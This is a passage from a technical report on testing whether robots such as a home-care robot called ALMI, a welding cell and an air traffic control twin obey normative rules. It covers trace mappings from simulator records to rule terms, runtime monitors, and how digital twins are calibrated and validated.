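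If the simulator's synthetic voice is poorer for accent B, the test also measures the quality of the voice. It leaves out dialect words that real speakers may use, because it deliberately keeps the wording the same. The simulated user with accent B is also not a twin of anyone in the flat, so the pair shows how ALMI would treat someone else in the user's place. The makers therefore need good recordings of other people's speech as well as data from her home.

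### Intentions, open terms and feelings

Some norms depend on facts that are not in any trace. Kekatos and colleagues describe an agent that plans medical evacuations. It obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and amends the cargo list so that only a free-text field mentions ammunition. Each step is permitted on its own, but crossing the line with that cargo misuses the marking. Whether the crossing is also perfidy, a treacherous abuse of the enemy's trust, depends on intent, and Kekatos and colleagues accept that a monitor can't establish intent. Their monitor blocks the crossing based on the marking, the cargo and the location.

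A rule that ALMI must not deceive the user has the same difficulty. If ALMI tells her that a nurse is coming when none is, the trace contains a false statement but doesn't show whether ALMI intended to mislead her. Testers could run the simulation twice, changing only ALMI's information about the nurse. If ALMI makes the same statement both times, the statement didn't depend on that information. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that ALMI intended to deceive her.

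"Reasonable" and "dignity" are also difficult because people can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether it was reasonable or dignified. Lawyers call such terms open-textured, meaning that some cases are clear but somebody has to decide the borderline ones. Suppose ALMI finds the user undressed on the bathroom floor and sends live video to the emergency operator. The video may help save her life, but she may find it humiliating. A more accurate simulation would not resolve whether sending it violated her dignity.

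A rule can mention a user's feelings as a condition for the robot's action or as a result of it. The curtain rule that Troquard and colleagues analyse has an exception under which the robot opens the curtains if the undressed user is highly distressed. Distress is a condition here, so a simulator can test the robot's response by setting the simulated user's distress to "high". But if the rule is that ALMI must not cause distress, the test is circular, because the simulated user's programmer chose what distresses her.

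The usual solution is a proxy, such as assent for autonomy or blurred video for dignity. The case for proxies is strong because a monitor can apply them consistently to thousands of runs, and stakeholders can read and debate them before anyone deploys the robot. But the verdict then covers only whether the robot satisfied the proxy, which may differ from whether it complied with the norm. A robot that repeats its question until a tired user says "yes" has obtained assent but hasn't respected her autonomy. One that switches off its camera to spare her embarrassment may fail a rule requiring blurred video, although it has protected her dignity.

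A human judge can take such circumstances into account, as courts do when they decide what was reasonable. A language model could judge far more runs at lower cost. But people disagree, a model can make systematic errors, and both can judge only what was recorded. A transcript of the fall would omit the user's expression. A judge's opinion of a recording is therefore also a kind of proxy. A sensible compromise is to use explicit proxies for routine runs, have people review a sample, and ask potential users whether they agree with the results.

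The report should also distinguish uncertainty in a judge's assessment from uncertainty caused by an unfinished run. Kekatos and colleagues use "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated" for judgements that rest on a heuristic, even if the run is complete. In their implementation the heuristic is a fixed list of words, with no measured error rate, and it can't produce a definite violation by itself. Their rules concern only the past and the present, so a longer run never changes a verdict. They acknowledge that a duty such as getting a casualty to a surgical facility would leave the verdict on an unfinished run uncertain, and that the two kinds of uncertainty would then need separate values. Checking ALMI would also require both values. A longer recording can settle whether a user who is still waiting gets her reminder, but it can't remove the doubt that comes from relying on a language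 model to judge whether the reminder was rude.

The following table sets out what simulated runs can show about each kind of norm.

| Kind of norm | What one run shows | What many runs show | What no run shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited prohibition (never film the user undressed) | A violation, if one occurs | How often violations occur in the simulated situations | That ALMI will never violate it |
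| Duty with a deadline (R2) or time-limited prohibition (in R3') | Whether ALMI complied on that occasion | How often ALMI complies | That it will comply on every future occasion |
| Duty without a deadline (give a postponed reminder eventually) | Fulfilment, if it occurs | How long fulfilment usually takes | That ALMI will never fulfil it |
| Duty after a breach (alert a neighbour after a missed call) | Whether ALMI did so, if it first missed the call | How reliably it does so when testers make the call fail | That it will do so after every missed call |
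| Permission (the user may send ALMI away) | That it is possible in one situation | In which of the tested situations it is possible | That it is possible in every situation, or impossible in one |
| Equal treatment or confidentiality | Nothing about the comparison | A violation, if a pair differs, and how often pairs differ | That no pair would ever differ |
| Intention, open terms or feelings | Whether ALMI satisfied a proxy or a judge | How consistently it does so, and how often proxies and judges agree | That the proxy or judge has captured the norm |

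## Connecting the rule's terms to what the simulator records

A simulator records body positions, sensor readings and messages between software components, many times a second. The trace mapping has to turn that record into events like *HumanOnFloor* before a monitor can check R3', and any mistake in the mapping carries over to the verdict. If the mapping misses a fall, a run in which the user lay on the floor all night counts as compliant.

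The mapping is half of the missing formal link that Calinescu and colleagues describe. The other half connects the twin to the real system.

### What a sound mapping must do

Let *w* stand for everything that happens in one simulated run, and μ(*w*) for the trace that the mapping makes from it. Let τ(*w*) be the trace that the rule's authors would write down if they could watch the run from every angle with a stopwatch. The mapping is sound for a rule R if two things hold for every run that the simulator can produce:

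- If the monitor returns "satisfied" for μ(*w*), then τ(*w*) satisfies R.
- If the monitor returns "violated" for μ(*w*), then τ(*w*) violates R.

The monitor is always allowed to return "undecided", so a mapping that never led to a verdict would be sound but useless. Soundness also depends on the rule. A mapping that misidentifies assent is unsound for R3' but may be sound for R2, which doesn't mention assent.

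The two traces need not be identical. Suppose the mapping finds every fall and every call, adds no false ones, gets the measures right, and places each event within ε seconds of its proper time. The delay between a fall and a call can then be wrong by at most 2ε. If ε is five seconds and the limit is four minutes, the monitor can safely return "satisfied" for a measured delay of up to 3 minutes 50 seconds and "violated" for one above 4 minutes 10 seconds. It should return "undecided" for delays in between. This margin does not make up for a fall that the mapping misses.

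Nobody can prove a mapping sound the way FDR proves a design compliant, because τ exists only in the judgement of the rule's authors. Certifying a mapping therefore takes several people. Engineers can verify that a program implements a definition, but the rule's authors have to decide whether a person kneeling to look under the bed is "on the floor". Only the people who maintain the simulator know whether a channel labelled "speech" contains what the user said or what the robot heard. In the process that Calinescu and colleagues describe, terms are matched to sensor data and dialogue during implementation, after the stakeholders have repaired the rules.

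To check the mapping, carers could watch replays of, say, 200 simulated falls and note the time of each one without seeing the mapping's output. Comparing their times with that output would give estimates of ε and the share of falls the mapping misses. If two carers time the same fall four seconds apart, we can't expect any mapping to be much more accurate than that.

The robot already contains a mapping, since its guardrails use the same terms. Reusing it for the test saves work and keeps the definitions consistent, but the test then can't reveal mistakes in the mapping.

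### R3' worked through

Even a short rule needs many decisions. These are the ones for R3':

| Term | What the simulator might record | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| *HumanOnFloor* | Height and posture of the simulated body | How low, for how long, and whether kneeling counts |
| *humanAssents* | The wish programmed into the simulated user, her words, or the robot's transcript of them | Which of the three counts, and whether "I suppose so" is assent |
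| *userResponsive* | Movement and speech | Whether a groan is a response, and how long to wait for one |
| *CallEmergencySupport* | The command to dial, the connection, the operator's answer | Which of these moments is the call |
| Time | A clock in milliseconds | When a minute begins and ends |

Suppose the mapping issues *HumanOnFloor* once the user's torso has been below 30 centimetres for five seconds, so that picking up a spoon doesn't count. The event then comes five seconds after she lands, so someone must decide whether the four minutes include those seconds. The mapping must also turn a continuing state into a single event, because issuing *HumanOnFloor* for every low reading would record one fall as thousands.

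Converting milliseconds into minutes can change the rule considerably. Suppose the one-minute tocks of the ALMI example occur on the whole minutes of the simulator's clock, and the user falls at 10:00:01. The rule allows four tocks before the call, at 10:01, 10:02, 10:03 and 10:04, so the robot complies if it calls at 10:04:59, almost five minutes after the fall. The conversion can also shorten the prohibition. If she falls at 10:00:59 and refuses help, a tock passes one second later and the prohibition ends. One-second tocks reduce both errors to less than a second. They give a model checker far more states to search but add almost no work for a monitor that reads a finished recording.

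The measures cause more trouble than the clock, because R3' uses their values at the moment of the fall, before the robot can ask the user anything. Assume that *humanAssents* is false until she says yes. The verdict then depends on how the mapping treats *userResponsive* in the meantime:

| Value of *userResponsive* before the robot has asked | User is unconscious | User is conscious and refuses after 15 seconds |
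|---|---|---|
| Last known value (true, from breakfast) | The robot must hold off for a minute and never has to call | The robot must hold off for a minute |
| False | The robot must call within four minutes | The robot must call within four minutes, despite her refusal |
| Unknown | Undecided | Undecided |

No row gives a sensible result for both users. A mapping could wait and use the robot's value after asking, but that departs from the published meaning of the rule. With one-minute tocks, an answer that comes before the next tock might still count as simultaneous with the fall, so the finer clock makes this problem more visible. The better remedy is to change the rule by adding an event, perhaps *CheckComplete*, that the robot issues once it has asked the user and waited 20 seconds for an answer. One rule would require the check soon after a fall, and R3' would start from the result of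 that check.

### Ground truth and perception

A simulator can record both what happened (the ground truth) and what the robot perceived, and the two records can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose the user falls unconscious behind the sofa while ALMI is in the kitchen, and the mapping treats *userResponsive* as false until she responds.

| Time since the fall | Ground truth | ALMI's perception |
|---|---|---|
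| 0:00 | The user falls (*HumanOnFloor*) | Nothing |
| 3:10 | She is still on the floor | The camera recognises her (*HumanOnFloor*) |
| 3:15 | ALMI asks whether she is okay | ALMI waits for an answer |
| 4:40 | ALMI calls emergency support | ALMI calls emergency support |
| Delay from *HumanOnFloor* to the call | 4:40, so R3' is violated | 1:30, so R3' is satisfied |

The opposite can also happen if ALMI mistakes a coat on the floor for a person, looks again, recognises the coat and does not call. The perceived trace violates R3' because it contains *HumanOnFloor* and no call. The ground truth contains no fall, so the rule never applied.

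Calinescu and colleagues define a trigger as an event that the agent monitors, which suggests checking the rule against the perceived trace. But the rule is meant to get the user help within four minutes of falling, whether or not a camera has seen her, and that is a reason to check the ground truth. Testers should probably check both, because comparing the results helps to locate the fault. If both traces violate the rule, the robot's decisions are too slow. If only the ground truth does, the fault lies in the robot's perception or in how rarely it looks into the living room. In a real flat, this comparison would need extra cameras or an observer.

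The simulator's ground truth for assent is a variable that the programmer set, such as "wants help", from which the simulator generates the user's words. It is less reliable than the term "ground truth" suggests, because a real person on the floor may not have decided whether she wants help.

A simulated user who doesn't respond would also expose the missing *userResponsive* condition in the published guardrail for R3'. A tester who simulates only users who answer will miss it, because ALMI calls if the user agrees and doesn't call if she refuses, which R3' allows. But if she is unconscious, ALMI's planning software requests a call after 40 seconds, and the guardrail blocks that request and every later one because *humanAssents* is false. After four minutes without a call, the monitor returns "violated".

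The monitor gives the right verdict only if the mapping is correct. If the mapping keeps the value of *userResponsive* from breakfast, the monitor records that a responsive user has withheld assent, and ALMI passes. The same happens if the tester copies the guardrail's condition into the monitor, which is a good reason to have different people write the guardrail and the monitor.

### The welding cell

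The terms are easier to map in the factory twin that Douthwaite and colleagues built, which copies a real process at a British plant. An operator and a robot arm exchange parts across a shared table, and the arm takes them to a spot welder. This keeps the operator away from the welder, but one side of the cell is open and the operator can walk in. A light barrier at the table and a laser scanner at the foot of the welder detect intrusions.

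If the operator enters at a dangerous moment, a safety controller has to respond. It can stop the welder, limit the arm's speed or force, or switch to a safer task, and it resumes the work once the danger has passed. The team first analysed the hazards and made an abstract model of the cell. A tool called YAP synthesised the controller from that model, using a probabilistic model checker, which calculates how likely a model is to reach a given state. YAP then generated code that could run inside the twin. The team had to show that this code, once connected to the simulated machines, still met the safety conditions they had checked in the model.

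A module that the team called a snooper recorded the messages to and from the controller. They travel on seven channels:

- the safety mode of the cell
- the robot's location
- the welder's activity
- the robot's activity
- the range detector, with the values far, near and close
- the light barrier
- notifications to the operator, such as an instruction to leave the cell

Simple conversion rules turned the messages into time series, for example the state of the light barrier over time. A separate program then checked the series against predicates in metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the "always" (G) and "eventually" (F) of ordinary temporal logic. The controller should, for instance, interrupt a weld soon after the operator enters. With a limit of *d* seconds, one could write this as

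G((operatorEnters ∧ welding) → F≤d ¬welding).

Another predicate required the controller to mitigate every hazard, so that none could disappear unacknowledged.

The team randomly varied how long the operator waited at each of five points along a path. The operator always finished within 20 seconds, which left the robot time to complete its work. The team ran 100 tests of 30 seconds each, in under two hours on an ordinary laptop processor. The runs included every sensor state, and the operator interfered at every stage of the process. No run violated a safety condition, but 100 runs give only a loose upper limit on how often violations occur.

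Douthwaite and colleagues conclude that the results support the claim that the cell is safe if a single operator uses it. They also simulated misuse by two operators, which the controller's design doesn't allow for. They ran the twin offline in these tests and leave improvements in its fidelity to future work.

The mapping was simple because the predicates and the channels use the same terms. The welder outputs "welding" as a value, whereas no device in ALMI's flat outputs a value for assent. Nobody proved the conversion rules correct, but the simpler mapping left fewer places for mistakes.

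Predicates here can also use either ground truth or the controller's perception, and the choice matters. The recorded messages include the hazards that the controller identified. A predicate that relied on those messages would have nothing to check when a person was in the scanner's blind spot, because the controller would not have identified a hazard. Douthwaite and colleagues point out that the twin can also measure the distance between the operator and the robot regardless of blind spots, so a second set of predicates could use that distance.

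### Normative terms in a factory

The University of Toronto's *CSI Cobot (Confident Safety Integration for Collaborative Robots)* contains a set of SLEEC rules from the same project, which declares 21 events and 13 measures. The rules are for a different robot, which the University of Toronto's *CSICobot (Confident Safely Integration for Collaborative Robots)* describes as an arm on a mobile base, meant to tend machine tools. Applying them to the welding cell is therefore only an exercise, but it shows which kinds of term a twin can supply.

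| Term in the rules | Nearest recorded channel | Can a mapping supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| *RobotStopAction* | Robot activity and safety mode | Yes, once somebody decides whether an idle robot counts as stopped |
| *humanInRange* | Range detector | Yes, within the limits of the scanner |
| *InformHuman* | Notification | Partly, because the channel shows that the cell issued a warning but not that the operator noticed it |
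| *RobotMoving* | Robot location | Partly, because the arm can move without leaving the table |
| *HumanSaysStop* | None | Not until the simulated operator can speak |
| *humanConsents* | None | Not until somebody models consent |
| *AssignLiability* | None | No |
| *ConsiderAppearance* | None | No |

Engineers can fill some of these gaps. For example, they could simulate the operator's speech and give the robot a microphone, so that *HumanSaysStop* would have a counterpart in the simulator. Until then, the rule that the robot must stop when a person tells it to would pass in all 100 runs, because nobody ever tells it to stop. This is a vacuous pass, meaning that the run satisfies the rule only because the rule's trigger never occurred. A report that lists vacuous passes together with real ones is misleading.

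Rule R10 requires *AssignLiability* when the robot is being prepared for work. A more detailed model of the factory wouldn't fill this gap, because companies settle liability in contracts and insurance policies. An engineer could make the simulator issue *AssignLiability* at the start of every run, but then the rule would always pass, whether or not anyone had assigned liability. A lawyer's reading of the contract would be much better evidence. *ConsiderAppearance* likewise seems to concern a choice that the designers make before the robot is at work.

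Other terms need rewriting before anyone can map them. R1 requires the event *AvoidBumping* when the robot moves. A simulator records collisions but sends no message when a collision doesn't happen, so R1 would be easier to check as a prohibition on bumping into people. While correcting the rules, the stakeholders also proposed the event *ActionHumanRandom*, after which the robot must stop. The simulated operator's waiting times are random, but a random six-second wait looks the same as a deliberate one.

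Attempting the mapping is therefore useful even before a twin exists. It shows which rules a simulation can test, which need a better simulator, and which require a document audit. The stakeholders could do it with a list of channels and a table like the one above.

### Four routes to a formal link

Several groups have built tools that could provide part of the missing mapping from a rule's terms to the simulator's records. The tools differ in how much they prove and in where they define that mapping.

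#### RoboStar

RoboChart belongs to RoboStar, a framework of modelling languages that also includes RoboSim, a language for simulations. *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* (Ye, Foster and Woodcock, 2023) briefly describes RoboSim. A RoboSim model contains a *d-model* of the control software and a *p-model* of the robot's physical behaviour. A platform mapping relates each variable, event and operation in the software to continuous quantities in the physical model.

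The d-model is meant to be a refinement of the RoboChart design, which means that it does nothing the design forbids. The argument for compliance is then short:

traces(simulated software) ⊆ traces(design) ⊆ traces that the rule allows.

FDR can check both steps, so a proof about the design carries over to the simulated software. The platform mapping is also a large part of the trace mapping that R3' needs. It could state, for instance, that *HumanOnFloor* occurs when a body's height in the physical model falls below 30 centimetres. Because the mapping is part of a mathematical model, engineers can reason about it.

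The proof assumes that the platform mapping describes the sensors correctly. One of Ye and colleagues' examples is a robot that searches for dangerous gas. In its RoboChart model, gas readings arrive as an event, and nothing in the design determines whether they are accurate. For ALMI, somebody would also have to model a user who falls, mumbles and changes her mind.

Such proofs take considerable work. Ye and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to build a program that lets people step through a RoboChart model, choosing what the environment does and watching how the model responds. They had to translate their two example models by hand, then used FDR to confirm that the original semantics allows the scenarios they explored.

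#### Monitors generated from FRET

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) translates requirements written in a restricted form of English into metric temporal logic. In *Monitoring ROS2*, Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022) extended a chain of tools that turns these formulas into monitors that run on ROS2, the second version of the Robot Operating System. Software components in ROS2 exchange messages on named channels called topics. In the paper's example, if a drone's motor current and the wind speed both stay above their thresholds for ten seconds, the current must drop back within another ten.

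The tools generate the monitor automatically, which removes many opportunities for error, and the resulting code always finishes in a predictable time. The monitor's results still depend on correct input. The user has to supply a file that lists each variable in the formula, its type and the topic that publishes it. For ALMI, one line might connect *HumanOnFloor* to the robot's fall detector. If the user changed that line to a topic with the simulator's record of the fall, the same monitor would check the rule against the ground truth. The file only connects names, so another program has to work out from the body's height that a fall has happened.

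The monitors run again whenever a message arrives, using the latest value of every other variable. They may therefore evaluate a new fall using an old value of *userResponsive*, as in the breakfast example. Perez and colleagues would like to offer other policies, such as running on a fixed clock or waiting until all inputs have changed. The monitors send an empty message when they detect a violation and otherwise send nothing. If somebody misspells a topic and no data arrive, the result looks the same as compliance, so a tester needs a separate check that every input is receiving data.

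#### Temporal logic and Datalog

Mirani, in *Towards Incorporating Normative Requirements In Autonomous Systems Using Datalog* (2025), extends FRET to accept SLEEC rules directly. The extension uses the translation into classical logic that Troquard and colleagues developed, and produces both a temporal formula and a program in Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from sets of facts. The program works out which obligations follow from the observed conditions and compares them with the observed actions. For a duty to call support, the central line is

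violation_of_callSupport() :- callSupport(), !observed_callSupport().

A violation occurs if the duty to call support follows from the rules and nobody has observed the call. This definition assumes that the observations are correct, and Mirani leaves it to the system to supply them, for example from its sensors.

The method doesn't support deadlines yet, so it can't handle R3'. An obligation takes effect immediately, so a robot that called ten seconds after the fall would already have violated the rule. Missing data can also cause errors, because Datalog treats an absent fact as false. If no observation of *userResponsive* reaches the program, the user counts as unresponsive and the robot has to call. That is the safer default if the user is unconscious, but it follows from Datalog's convention rather than from a deliberate decision about falls.

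Prohibitions raise a similar question. In Mirani's example, a robot must not open the window while the user is underdressed, and the program represents this as an obligation called *not_open*. Under the general scheme, a violation occurs when *not_open* is due but not observed. Applying this scheme requires defining what counts as observing that the window was not opened, and over what period.

#### SLEEC@run.time

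SLEEC@run.time is the closest thing to a working connection between SLEEC rules and a simulated robot. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues built it for a humanoid robot called ARI (*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, 2026). In their scenario, ARI follows nine rules while helping patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre keep to their diets and exercises. One rule applies when a patient stops exercising. ARI normally shows the next exercise after a minute. If the patient did too few repetitions, ARI encourages them or, if it has already done so, asks on its screen how they want to continue. If the patient has physical problems, ARI suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

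The system enforces the rules while the robot works. A component called the Condition Processor turns sensor data into the conditions that the rules mention. A formal model of the rules then determines what the robot must do, and another component translates that obligation into tasks. The model is an abstract state machine, a mathematical description of how a system's state changes from step to step. It includes part of the trace mapping, so the rule's authors can find and dispute that part. For example, a room counts as "too warm" at 26 degrees Celsius or above. Other conditions, such as whether the patient is exercising, enter the model only as true or false.

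De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 test cases with random values for the conditions and worked out which obligations the rules prescribe in each. The system produced the expected obligations in all 750, taking 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. In 5,500 further tests with artificial rule sets, model evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it stayed small for rule sets of the sizes published so far.

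This is good evidence that the software derives the right obligation from given conditions, but not that ARI recognises those conditions, because the test program supplied the values in place of the robot's perception. The framework's central definition has the same limitation. A state is "ethics-respectful" if it triggers none of the rules, so the system's state may still count as ethics-respectful when a patient collapses out of the camera's view. The four experts interviewed about the rules were computer scientists or researchers in related fields. No nurses or patients were interviewed, although they might be the best judges of when an exercise has caused a "physical issue".

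The published code and data, GSSI Robotics' *Enforcing Ethics at Runtime in Autonomous Systems*, include a simulated ARI that other researchers can run. It is an ordinary simulation rather than a digital twin, because no data tie it to a particular centre. The team also demonstrated the exercise rule on a real ARI. The formal model can express time limits, but the prototype on the robot doesn't implement them yet, so it couldn't enforce the four-minute limit in R3'. Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) describe a related design in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*. A component listens for changes in the conditions and switches the robot to the matching version of a task. This design also relies on the robot to detect the conditions, and they report no tests of it.

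#### What R3' would need

To check R3' in a twin, a team could combine these tools. A RoboSim-style platform mapping could define *HumanOnFloor* by the position of the simulated body. FRET could express the four-minute limit and generate the monitor, which the team would run once on the ground truth and once on ALMI's perception. The team would keep the thresholds in a file that the rule's authors can read, as is done with the 26-degree threshold for ARI.

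None of this defines *humanAssents*, because no physical quantity can stand in for agreeing to a call the way a body's height can stand in for being on the floor. The team would need recordings of people answering the robot, including frightened, confused and hard-of-hearing people, and several listeners to judge which answers amount to assent. The team could then score the mapping against those judgements, and should report the score next to every verdict that depends on the mapping.

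## Building the twin and testing its fidelity

Even with a sound trace mapping, a verdict on a simulated run applies to the real flat only if the simulated robot, rooms and user behave enough like the real ones. Modellers call this fidelity, and it depends on the question the twin is used to answer. Suppose a twin reproduces ALMI's movements to the millimetre, but its simulated user refuses help after one fall in ten and the real user after four in ten. The twin is well suited to checking whether ALMI bumps into the table. But if ALMI mishears one refusal in twenty and calls immediately, it breaks R3' after 2 percent of real falls and only 0.5 percent of simulated ones.

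### What each rule needs from the twin

A plant pot is a simple example. Khedr, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A System-of-Systems Case Study for the Verification of Composed Digital Twins*, model a greenhouse in which every pot has a moisture sensor, a pump and a twin that predicts when the soil will dry out. They write the qualities of a good twin as checkable properties. One property limits the error in the predicted moisture:

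|moisture(twin) − moisture(pot)| ≤ ε.

Another fidelity test requires the twin's moisture to be below the watering threshold exactly when the pot's is. For a rule that dry plants must get water, this agreement matters more than the size of the twin's error. If the threshold is 30 percent, a twin that predicts 31 for a pot at 29 is off by only 2 points but would leave a dry plant without water. Predicting 60 for a pot at 80 is a much larger error, but the decision not to water is still right.

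To find out which quantities their twin must model accurately, ALMI's makers can list those that could affect the verdict on each rule, vary each one over a plausible range, and keep those that can change the verdict.

| Rule | What the twin must get right | What matters much less |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (announce the meal within ten minutes, or postpone if the user is busy) | How often she is busy at mealtimes, whether ALMI can tell, and how long its other errands last | ALMI's exact speed and route |
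| R3' (call within four minutes of a fall, or hold off for one minute if she refuses) | Where she falls, how long ALMI takes to find her and drop its errand, whether she responds, how long she takes, and how often she refuses | How exactly she lands, and the position of ALMI's arm |

ALMI has ten minutes under R1, so it hardly matters whether it crosses the flat in 50 seconds or 60. But if the simulated user is never busy at mealtimes, the runs never test whether ALMI postpones the reminder.

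R3' leaves less time. Suppose that in the twin ALMI needs 90 seconds to find the user, 30 to drop its errand, 15 to get an answer and 15 to place the call, for a total of 150 seconds, well within the 240-second limit. A 20 percent error in the time for dropping the errand changes the total by six seconds. But if the real user takes two minutes to say yes, the total is 255 seconds and ALMI breaks the rule.

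The twin must also reproduce how the quantities vary together. Suppose ALMI finds the user after 20 seconds in half of all falls and after 150 seconds in the other half, and she answers after 10 seconds in half and after 80 seconds in the other half. Everything else takes 30 seconds. ALMI is late only when both times are long. If the two times are independent, that happens in a quarter of falls. But a user who falls in the bathroom may be both harder to find and harder to hear. If the long times always coincide, ALMI is late in half of all falls. A twin that treated the times as independent would then estimate half the real violation rate, even if it matched the real distribution of each time.

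### Calibration and validation

Calibration means adjusting the twin until it reproduces data from the real system, and validation means testing it on data not used in the adjustment. For example, the twin should reproduce how long the user takes to answer a question. The makers can't wait for her to fall before measuring this, but they could record her answers to 300 ordinary questions over two months. They might fit the simulated user to the first six weeks and test it on the rest. Holding back whole weeks is better than holding back randomly chosen answers, which can come from the same afternoons as the answers used for fitting. The television noise and her mood would then be the same in both sets, making the test too easy.

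Next, the makers have to compare distributions, since a correct average can hide the slow answers that cause violations. Two measures are common. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which one would have to shift the values of one distribution to obtain the other, in the original units. Neither takes the rule into account. In this invented example, the other steps before the call take 60 seconds:

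| | Time to answer | KS distance from the real user | Wasserstein distance | Late calls under R3' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real user | 10 s in nine cases of ten, 200 s in the tenth | | | 10% |
| Twin A | Always 10 s | 0.1 | 19 s | 0% |
| Twin B | 29 s in nine cases of ten, 219 s in the tenth | 0.9 | 19 s | 10% |

Twin B predicts the violation rate exactly and twin A misses every violation, even though twin A has a far better KS distance and their Wasserstein distances are equal. The makers should therefore also compare the share of answers that would make the call late.

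They should set the acceptance threshold before they look at the held-back data, because any result is easy to accept afterwards. They can derive the threshold from the rule. An error of five seconds is harmless if ALMI has 90 seconds to spare in the twin, but it can reverse the verdict if ALMI has only three.

The makers also have to report two kinds of uncertainty. The first is the variation in the user's answers from one evening to the next, which the twin should reproduce. The second comes from limited data. If none of 30 recorded answers takes more than three minutes, the true share of answers that take longer could still be almost 10 percent. More recordings reduce only the second kind of uncertainty.

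Finally, the makers have to repeat the procedure when something relevant changes. A hearing aid, a new sofa or an update to the speech recogniser can make an earlier validation obsolete.

### The Bluebird twin of UK airspace

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic services, has carried out much of this procedure for air traffic control. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's twin of the upper airspace controlled from London. The twin is designed to train and test AI agents that instruct aircraft to climb, descend, turn or change speed. The most important rule for these agents is that aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, which is easy to check.

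The twin draws on records of over 20 million flights since 2016, including radar positions about every six seconds, flight plans, weather, and the controllers' instructions. A tester chooses one or more sectors of airspace for the agent to control. The twin simulates the aircraft there and replays all the others from the records.

The standard model of aircraft performance, BADA, predicts a single path for a given type of aircraft and set of instructions. Real aircraft differ in weight, airline procedures and how soon the pilot reacts. The Bluebird team therefore corrects BADA with past flights. In a descent, for example, the drag at altitude *h* is

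D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …,

where μ is the average curve, the φs are typical ways in which flights depart from it, and the α's are random weights whose distribution the team fitted to the data. Each draw of the weights gives a different plausible descent, and BADA's energy equation keeps all of them physically possible.

#### How close it comes

The team tested the average prediction on a week of real traffic from July 2019, starting each simulation from recorded positions and giving the aircraft the recorded instructions. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the average error was 17 knots in airspeed, compared with 23 for BADA alone, and 566 feet per minute in rate of descent, compared with 1,009. This is a clear improvement, but if a descent error of that size persisted for two minutes, the predicted altitude would be off by more than the vertical separation standard. The test week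 also falls within the three months that the team elsewhere gives as its training period, so the test doesn't measure how well the model predicts another season.

The random descents need a different test, one that checks whether they vary as much as real ones. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, compare them with held-back flights by the same type of aircraft. The KS distances for airspeed, rate of descent and time to the bottom of the descent are all between 0.145 and 0.159. The time to the bottom has a KS distance of 0.158, so at some moment the share of aircraft that have finished descending differs by about 16 percentage points between twin and reality. Its Wasserstein distance is 32 seconds.

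The twin also reproduces 31 exercises from the college where NATS trains its controllers. Trainees had completed each exercise 32 times in the college's simulator. The team replayed the trainees' instructions in the twin and measured, every six seconds, how far each aircraft was from its position in the simulator. Instructors suggested that errors below 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally would hardly affect the conflicts between aircraft. The average error in every exercise was well below both thresholds.

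These thresholds are a good example of fidelity relative to a rule, since they come from people who know which errors would change the exercise. They are also half the separation standards. Two aircraft with errors just under 2.5 miles in opposite directions could appear 5 miles apart when they are in almost the same place, so an average over all aircraft is not enough. Keane and colleagues propose looking at the largest error along each path, which would reveal individual aircraft that the twin simulates badly. Because the comparison is with another simulator, it supports claims about the training exercises, not about real traffic.

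#### The assurance framework

Keane and colleagues organise the evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a general claim down into claims that evidence can support. The general claim is that the twin is accurate and faithful enough for its intended uses. Under it are eleven narrower claims in four groups:

| Part of the twin | What the team compares | Example of what must hold |
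|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | Prepared data with the real world | The radar records have no large gaps |
| Virtual environment | Replayed flights with the prepared data | No aircraft are missing, and each instruction has its recorded effect |
| Trajectory predictor | Predicted flights with the replay | Simulated descents vary as real ones do |
| Connection to AI agents | The agents' performance with standards for human controllers | The agent always keeps aircraft separated |

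The grouping helps locate errors. A replay involves no prediction, so if a replayed aircraft is in the wrong place, the fault lies in the data or in how the twin represents them. The framework also requires the team to write down and justify its assumptions. For example, the team assumes that the KS and Wasserstein distances are suitable measures for the descents, and justifies using both on the grounds that the Wasserstein distance is more sensitive to rare, extreme values.

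The records sometimes label the instruction "descend when ready" as "descend now", a kind of problem familiar to anyone who has tried to write a trace mapping. This error would make a simulated aircraft descend too early. Listening to millions of radio calls is impractical, so the team measures how long each pilot waited and uses that to correct the label.

Keane and colleagues don't claim that the twin has passed. They describe the case as a map of the evidence that somebody still has to produce, and they acknowledge several gaps:

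- The KS and Wasserstein distances have no fixed thresholds for failure. The team relies on whether the curves look similar and whether a new version improves on the last.
- The twin can't yet simulate holding patterns or conditional instructions, and it treats "at least this speed" as "exactly this speed".
- A live data feed would need continuous validation, which can only reveal an error after it has happened.
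- An agent and the twin might interact in ways that separate tests of each would miss, so they may need a joint assurance case.

The missing thresholds are the most serious of these gaps for anyone relying on a verdict, because without them nobody can say in advance which results would count against the twin. The team could derive them from the separation rule, for example by checking how often an error in the time of descent turns a safe crossing into a conflict.

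The data also exclude aircraft in an emergency. This suits the twin's present purpose but leaves out the situations in which a controller's judgement may matter most. ALMI's makers have the same problem, since their recordings will probably contain many routine activities, such as meals, but no falls.

### Contracts on the twin

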